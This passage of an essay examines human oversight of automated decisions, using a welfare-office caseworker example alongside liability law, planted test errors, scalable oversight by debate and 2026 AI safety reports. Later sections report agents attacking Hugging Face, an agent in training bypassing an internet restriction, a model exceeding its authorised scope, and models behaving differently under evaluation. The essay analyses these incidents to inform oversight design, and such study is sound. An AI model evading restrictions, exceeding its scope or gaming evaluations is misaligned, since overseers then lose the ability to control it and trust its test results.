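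Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing and so breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. But the longer the exchange, the harder it is to tell which answer or computation led to a bad result. They conclude that the trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it is "unavoidable".

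The welfare office's software might ask the caseworker eight yes-or-no questions about a claim, including whether two people in a flat live as a couple, and then refuse the claim. If the office recorded her answers, and the software always gives the same output for the same input, an investigator can run the claim again eight times, changing one answer each time. If the result changes only when the answer about the couple does, the investigator knows which judgment to examine. Running all 256 combinations would also take little time. In this case, the more explainable system also makes it easier to trace who is responsible.

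Chiodo and colleagues have a stronger case when later questions depend on earlier answers. If the investigator changes the third answer, the software may ask a fourth question that the caseworker never saw, and someone has to guess how she would have answered. If the software has changed since the decision, the investigator may not be able to repeat the exchange at all. So only some designs can avoid the trade-off.

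Simpler systems also make it easy to name a person, but it is doubtful that they make responsibility clear. Chiodo and colleagues themselves use Uber's test car as an example of trivial monitoring, and they object that its driver became a scapegoat. Without the car's detailed records, the public might have known little more than that a woman was watching television at the wheel. The explanation based on those records complicated the question of blame by adding Uber's decisions, but it also made a fair answer possible.

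### The deployer, the maker, or whoever could have prevented it

The Tempe crash doesn't help much in deciding whether to blame the organisation that uses a system or the company that makes it, because Uber was both. In the Key Largo crash, McGee was both the user and the supervisor. In the welfare office case, the user, maker and supervisor are all different parties, so it is better for comparing them.

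Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a change in the benefit rules will make the software wrongly refuse one claim in 50 for 60 working days. That would affect 480 families, and if each wrongful refusal does £1,000 of harm, the expected loss is £48,000. These figures and the costs below are invented, including £20 for an hour of checking, and the two tests are assumed to reveal the fault.

| Who | Precaution | Cost for this office | Negligent to omit it? |
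|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Spend ten minutes on every claim | £80,000, and over eight times her working hours | No |
| Office | Check 500 decisions after the rule change | About £1,700 | Yes |
| Maker | Test the software for the new rules | £200, if 100 offices share a £20,000 test | Yes |

Making the office liable has practical advantages, because claimants know who refused them and the office sets the caseload, targets and override rules. Management set NaviHealth's one per cent target, for instance, and better software wouldn't have removed it. But an office may be unable to find a fault deep inside a product it bought, and its contract may prevent it from recovering the money from the supplier.

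The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the principle of the "cheapest cost avoider", which places liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That is often the maker, who can fix a fault once for everybody. However, *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes how makers can use a supervising human as a liability shield. They limit their liability by contract, and they can argue that human error caused the harm. In some American states, an injured person who was even partly at fault recovers nothing. If the maker tells a customer to supervise a product and he is hurt when he fails to, he could therefore lose his claim. Tschider proposes moving liability to the people outside the loop who design, train and test the system.

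Under strict liability, a maker pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves it was careless. This would remove many of these arguments. Htin opposes strict liability for AI because it could burden innovation and open-source developers with risks they couldn't foresee. He would keep negligence but presume that a developer was negligent when its system causes harm nobody can explain, unless the developer shows that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This helps victims who can't see inside the software, but a developer can still produce the right documents for a bad product.

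If liability followed the actual power to prevent harm, both the office and the maker would be liable in this example, and the caseworker would not. This is the fairest of these rules, but victims might have to fight a long case about what each party could have done. Organisations might also try to avoid having that power, for example by never testing their software so they can say they didn't know. A court can deal with this by considering the precautions that a party could reasonably have taken, as the Hand formula does. Uber couldn't then use its car's lack of emergency braking as an excuse, because Uber itself had switched the braking off.

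Chiodo and colleagues look to a 2006 House of Lords decision for a way to divide the damages. The case concerned workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. This left a worker short if one of the employers had gone bankrupt, and within months Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of them.

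The changed rule suits the welfare office better. A family that has lost its housing benefit could claim its full loss from the office, which could then recover the maker's share. For this to work, the law would have to stop the maker from excluding that liability in its contract. The caseworker would be responsible only for what she could control, such as ignoring an obvious mistake in a file she had opened, or recording that she had read a file when she hadn't.

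## Ways to restore control, or to do without the supervisor

The welfare caseworker may lack attention, understanding and skill, or the power to intervene, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, a better stop button doesn't help a caseworker who is no longer paying attention. If no remedy works at a reasonable price, the office can move control elsewhere or stop claiming that the caseworker has it.

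### Planting mistakes

Airports have long experience with supervisors who look for something that almost never appears. Security officers inspect X-ray images of bags, hardly any of which contain a bomb. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the officer it was a test. At many airports, EU rules require officers who catch too few of these images to take extra training and pass a test before screening bags again. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that officers at one European airport caught 88 per cent of the projected images.

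Planted images measure attention and may also restore it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this on students who searched for rare letters among similar shapes. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and several attempts to prevent this had failed, including filming people, making them wait before answering, and showing them which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at. But in one experiment with 81 students, planting extra targets raised the share of letters they found in the ordinary displays from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent, with hardly any false alarms.

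But when Becker and colleagues planted only one of two letters, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that planting mainly changed where they looked first, and didn't make them examine more of the display. If this carries over to the welfare office, planting claims in which the software has counted the rent twice will make the caseworker better at noticing that error, but not errors that nobody has thought to plant.

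A quarter of the displays in that experiment were planted. To match that share, the office would have to add 133 false claims to the caseworker's daily 400. A smaller number might still change what she learns from experience. In the earlier example of software with 99.9 per cent accuracy, only 2 per cent of odd-looking decisions were wrong. If the office plants eight odd-looking errors a day, the figure rises to about 30 per cent, and odd files become worth opening again. The office also has to make sure that any planted refusal she misses never reaches a real claimant.

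Planted errors have to look real. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 security officers rated a sample of planted images and judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent when it had added the threat to a bag. An officer who learns to recognise the fakes can score well without being good at finding guns.

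Small samples are also a poor basis for judging individuals. If the caseworker catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends combining a lot of data before judging anyone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could use it for other purposes, and that people may learn to score well instead of improving their oversight.

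### Chimes, breaks and practice

*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* describes an MIT experiment in which Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to restore attention with sound. The second-best operator in the earlier drone simulation had done well by switching his attention back and forth. To prompt other people to do the same, the researchers played chimes that came more often, then less often, in a repeating cycle. Nine students each completed two four-hour sessions, one with the chimes and one without.

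The chimes made no significant difference to the students' scores or attention. These students were distracted only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in the earlier experiment, so most didn't need reminding. Some were confused about why the computer was alerting them when they were already working. Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that alerts may help highly distracted people, because the most distracted student did better than average with the chimes and worse than average without them. But his own score was lower with the chimes, so this is weak evidence even about him.

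Breaks are a more common remedy, but there is little evidence about how long people should work between them. The EU lets airport officers inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. According to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, researchers know little about how officers' performance changes over that period.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a longer list of supports for people who oversee agents. A person might record her own decision before she sees the agent's, review related actions together instead of one at a time, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the work without AI. Her employer should also reward careful checking, and shouldn't ask her to oversee work she benefits from. The paper reports no trial of these proposals. Some have the advantage of not depending on the supervisor's judgement at the time.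 For example, a scheduled break helps someone who hasn't noticed that she is tired.

Practising without the machine could keep a supervisor both skilled and attentive. Suppose the caseworker decides 20 randomly chosen claims a day before she sees the software's answers, which takes 200 minutes at ten minutes each. This keeps her in practice and gives the office a warning system. If the software is 99 per cent accurate and she is 80 per cent accurate, they will disagree on about 21 claims in a five-day week. If a botched update cuts the software's accuracy to 80 per cent, they will disagree on about 32. The office could probably notice that rise within a week or two, even without knowing who was right in each case.

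She might also find this work more bearable. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people who knew the subject matter to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's particular weaknesses or make sure that borderline cases were graded fairly. These preferences may differ from what would help them catch more errors.

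### Rules for the whole system

These supports won't last long if the caseworker's manager can cancel them in a busy week. Crootof and colleagues therefore want the law to regulate people, machines and organisations together, and give three American examples.

The railroad rules are the most detailed. They cover systems that stop a train automatically to prevent an accident. The designer must keep the operator in the loop for at least 30 minutes at a time, warn her before she has to act, and tell her what the system did and why. Urgent information belongs in the centre of her view, and the display may use no more than seven colours. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience.

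After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear regulators began requiring certain applicants to show a control room design that reflects the latest knowledge of how people work with machines. The regulation contains little more than that requirement, and the details are in 563 pages of separate guidelines. For some medical devices, the regulator requires manufacturers to test whether the intended users can use the device effectively. Its design advice is much more general than the nuclear guidelines because patients and hospitals vary more than control rooms do.

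The railroad rule about assumptions would suit the welfare office. A supplier that relied on caseworkers to catch 60 per cent of the software's errors would have to say so. The office could then test this by planting errors and, if its staff caught only 20 per cent, report that figure to the supplier. At present, suppliers don't have to state the assumption, so nobody can show that it is false.

System-level rules can also give human supervisors power that training can't. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind it insists that its score doesn't replace the doctor's judgement, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution. Crootof and colleagues call this a double bind. A rule protecting doctors who record a good reason for their decision might free them from it, but a course on automation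 bias wouldn't.

Teaching people to distrust machines is also not enough. The captain of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain distrusted the ship's new navigation system after repeated glitches, so he often used a backup manual mode, which disabled safeguards that could have prevented the ship's collision in 2017.

Crootof and colleagues call their three examples successful, but they describe what the rules require and don't measure how many accidents the rules prevent. They also acknowledge that expert agencies enforce these rules at great cost, in industries where failures kill people, and that some of the examples don't involve automation. A train's controls may stay the same for years, while a supplier can change an AI model overnight, so detailed rules about screens could be out of date before an agency finishes writing them. It would be better to require an office to test people and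 software together after each important change, and to let the designer decide details such as the number of colours.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structure for oversight that could still work after such changes. It judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an office couldn't meet the standard by counting clicks. It also divides the work into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's report, a designer might watch for a decline in accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer might order retraining. Each person then has a job that she has some means of doing. But Gaube and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, so dividing it into layers doesn't guarantee that any layer works.

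### Two machines and a judge

If the caseworker can't understand the software's answer, another AI system might help her check it. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, because they are meant to keep working as AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them. One of the best-known is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In the welfare office it might work like this:

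1. The caseworker asks whether the office should refuse a claim.
2. One copy of an AI model argues for refusal and another argues against it. Both have read the whole file.
3. The first says that the claimant's income is above the limit, and cites a payslip dated 3 March.
4. The second replies that the payslip belongs to the claimant's brother.
5. They continue until the dispute depends on something she can check, such as the date of birth on the payslip.
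6. She checks it and chooses a winner. During training, developers reward the winning copy, so that the models learn to make arguments that survive scrutiny.

Assisted critique is simpler. One model answers, another lists possible faults in the answer, and the person checks each one. Both methods help the person understand by turning a hard question into easier ones, much as highlighting the route helped people in the maze experiment. They could also have helped the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues, some of whom missed defects because they ran only generic checks that could not reveal them.

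Debate depends on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. This is plausible for a payslip but less so for the ten-year forecast of homelessness, where the two models could argue about migration and interest rates without reaching any fact that settles the matter. The caseworker would then have to choose the more persuasive model.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that debate between models can help people reach correct answers. Two models that could read a story debated the answer to a question about it, and human judges who couldn't read the story then answered the question. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. But the debaters' advantage was access to the story. The judges could have answered most of the questions themselves if they had read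 it, so the experiment doesn't show that people can judge models that reason better than they do.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured AI models' general ability with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, and estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a stronger system. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player should score about ten points in every eleven, oversight succeeded in 51.7 per cent of cases in a debate game, 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a party game about hidden identities), 10.0 per cent when the overseer had to find a backdoor in code, and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

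These estimates come from artificial games, and a real overseer may have advantages the games leave out, such as more time or access to the system's internal workings. The estimates still suggest that the choice of method matters a great deal, and that even the best of the four would be a poor safeguard for an action the office couldn't undo.

### Who checks the checker?

An AI critic is another system that somebody has to supervise. If a third system checks the critic, somebody has to supervise the third system too, and so on.

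Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. In the Anthropic experiment, the automated check missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands. A second check with the same miss rate would let through about 13 of those 116 if its errors were independent of the first's, and all 116 if it were an exact copy. Most real checkers would fall in between, since models trained on similar data tend to share errors.

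*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how this could go wrong when AI systems do research on AI safety. Developers train the systems on human feedback, which rewards work that looks correct to human judges. The remaining errors may therefore be ones people don't notice, and they may differ from the errors human researchers make. Reviewers also have more work to read and less time for each piece. The paper predicts, based on how the systems learn rather than on measured error rates, that AI-generated research could contain more errors than human research even after people have reviewed it.

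Planted errors could measure how good an AI checker is, as they do with airport officers, but the checker may recognise the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leading models are starting to show reliable signs of situational awareness in experiments, which allows them to behave differently when they are being evaluated. Researchers have also elicited fairly simple deceptive outputs from models in laboratories. A high score on planted errors would then show that the checker can catch such errors, but it might not do so when it isn't being tested.

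The regress can end when a checker's work reduces to a question people can settle themselves. The caseworker can read the date of birth on a payslip, and a small, well-tested program can check a formal proof. Otherwise, somebody has to trust a checker based on its record, and decide beforehand how much harm it could do if that trust is misplaced.

### Proof before adoption

An institution can make that decision much better than a caseworker with one file in front of her. Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then be able to review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm before receiving approval.

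This reverses the burden of proof. The welfare office would have to show that a caseworker's checks work and that the software improves on her unaided decisions, rather than just promise that she will check the software. If the software were untrustworthy or violated basic rights, Green would forbid the office to use it even with a supervisor.

The proposal gives people power while they can still choose a different system, but it also has drawbacks. Nobody asks the office to prove that its existing caseworkers decide fairly, so a strict test for software could protect a worse human process. Public approval may also be a poor safeguard for people the public dislikes. For example, voters might approve a program that wrongly refuses benefits to migrants. Green's requirement that algorithms respect fundamental rights partly addresses this problem, if a court or regulator can enforce it against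 a popular decision.

A single approval also becomes outdated when the software changes. Outside auditors could repeat the tests if they can see the records, choose their own cases and publish bad results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests one such test for AI companies. Evaluators would tell an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate results in a closed copy of the company's working environment, then report the percentage of these actions that the company's oversight caught. Building a realistic copy would be difficult, and the paper notes that a controlled experiment doesn't quite measure how much oversight the company achieves in its real work. But a regulator would learn much more from the result than from a statement that humans oversee the system.

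### The power to halt

OpenAI showed in 2026 that an organisation can stop a system after moment-to-moment supervision has failed. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on hold until 28 August.

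On 20 September, an agent in training got around an internet restriction and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved software tools (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

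The shelved release is the best evidence here for organisational control, because OpenAI acted on a test before the public could use the model. The pauses came after agents had done something they shouldn't have. The new incident happened only 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, so the first pause evidently hadn't solved the problem.

These decisions don't show that anyone at OpenAI could have stopped an agent mid-attack, or that the company detects most of its agents' misconduct. They also don't show that the company would stop if a halt were more expensive, or if no outsider knew about the incident. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume. A regulator with the power to halt training would remove that conflict of interest, but the regulator would depend on the company for much of its information and might act too late or for political reasons.

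### Taking the person out

If a supervisor adds nothing, the office could remove her. The legal scholar Orly Lobel argues in *The Law of AI for Good* (2023) that lawmakers should compare AI with the fallible people who make decisions now, rather than with perfection. On this view, requiring a human can do harm when the human is less accurate or more biased than the machine.

Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, reaches a related conclusion in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision, and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would be better grounded. A risk score is usually called calibrated if, for example, about 20 per cent of the people it rates at 20 per cent risk have the bad outcome. Huq wants the right to include due process, privacy and equality as well.

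The caseworker can still do useful work if she no longer approves claims. Suppose again that a rule change makes the software wrongly refuse one claim in 50. Each day she examines 20 claims chosen at random and recognises 60 per cent of the wrong refusals among them.

| How the office learns of the fault | Working days, on average | Wrongful refusals by then |
|---|---|---|
| First successful appeal, as in the earlier example | 60 | 480 |
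| She catches one such error in the sample | About 4 | About 33 |
| She catches three such errors | About 12 or 13 | About 100 |

She no longer protects each claimant, and the office would have to say so. But she protects claimants as a group much better than an appeal does, and she has time to read what she examines. The office could still send her claims that the software handles badly, and claimants could still ask for a review.

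A claimant would find a right to a calibrated decision much harder to use than a right to speak to somebody. She can tell an official that the payslip is her brother's, but she can't test the software on 10,000 other people. Unless an auditor does this for her, and separately for groups such as people with three part-time jobs, her right depends on the office's own figures. Removing the supervisor also removes some protection when the software fails, though random checks and tests after each update would replace part of it. The case for removing the supervisor is therefore strongest where errors are easy to measure and reverse, and somebody outside the office measures them.

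### Keeping the machine out

Some scholars would reserve certain decisions for people even if a machine made them more accurately. Frank Pasquale argues in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) that AI should support human professionals instead of replacing them. He reasons partly that professions such as medicine and teaching involve judgement about what the work is for, which a measure of accuracy leaves out.

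Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a different reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should be open to judgment themselves. A juror could one day be a defendant herself, and knows what a conviction would mean for her. Software can't be in the defendant's position, however accurate it becomes. Crootof and colleagues likewise think that dignity might justify a central role for judges in sentencing, even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. They see no such reason to have a person aim at incoming missiles.

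The argument fits criminal punishment better than housing benefit. It also idealises human judges, who seldom face much risk of standing trial themselves. And the person harmed by a less accurate decision may not be the one who values being judged by a human. A defendant whom a judge wrongly jails could reasonably say he would have preferred the algorithm if it would have released him. One answer is to let defendants choose, but the choice would be unfair if a human hearing took a year and the algorithm decided the same day.

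A decision reserved for a human also needs protection from the influence of software that advises on it. If a judge sees a risk score before she has considered the case, she may follow it and again become a supervisor who only signs off. A court could withhold the score until she has recorded a provisional decision and her reasons, or not use a score at all. It could still use software for separate tasks such as finding precedents or scheduling hearings, although software that chooses which precedents she sees can influence her too.
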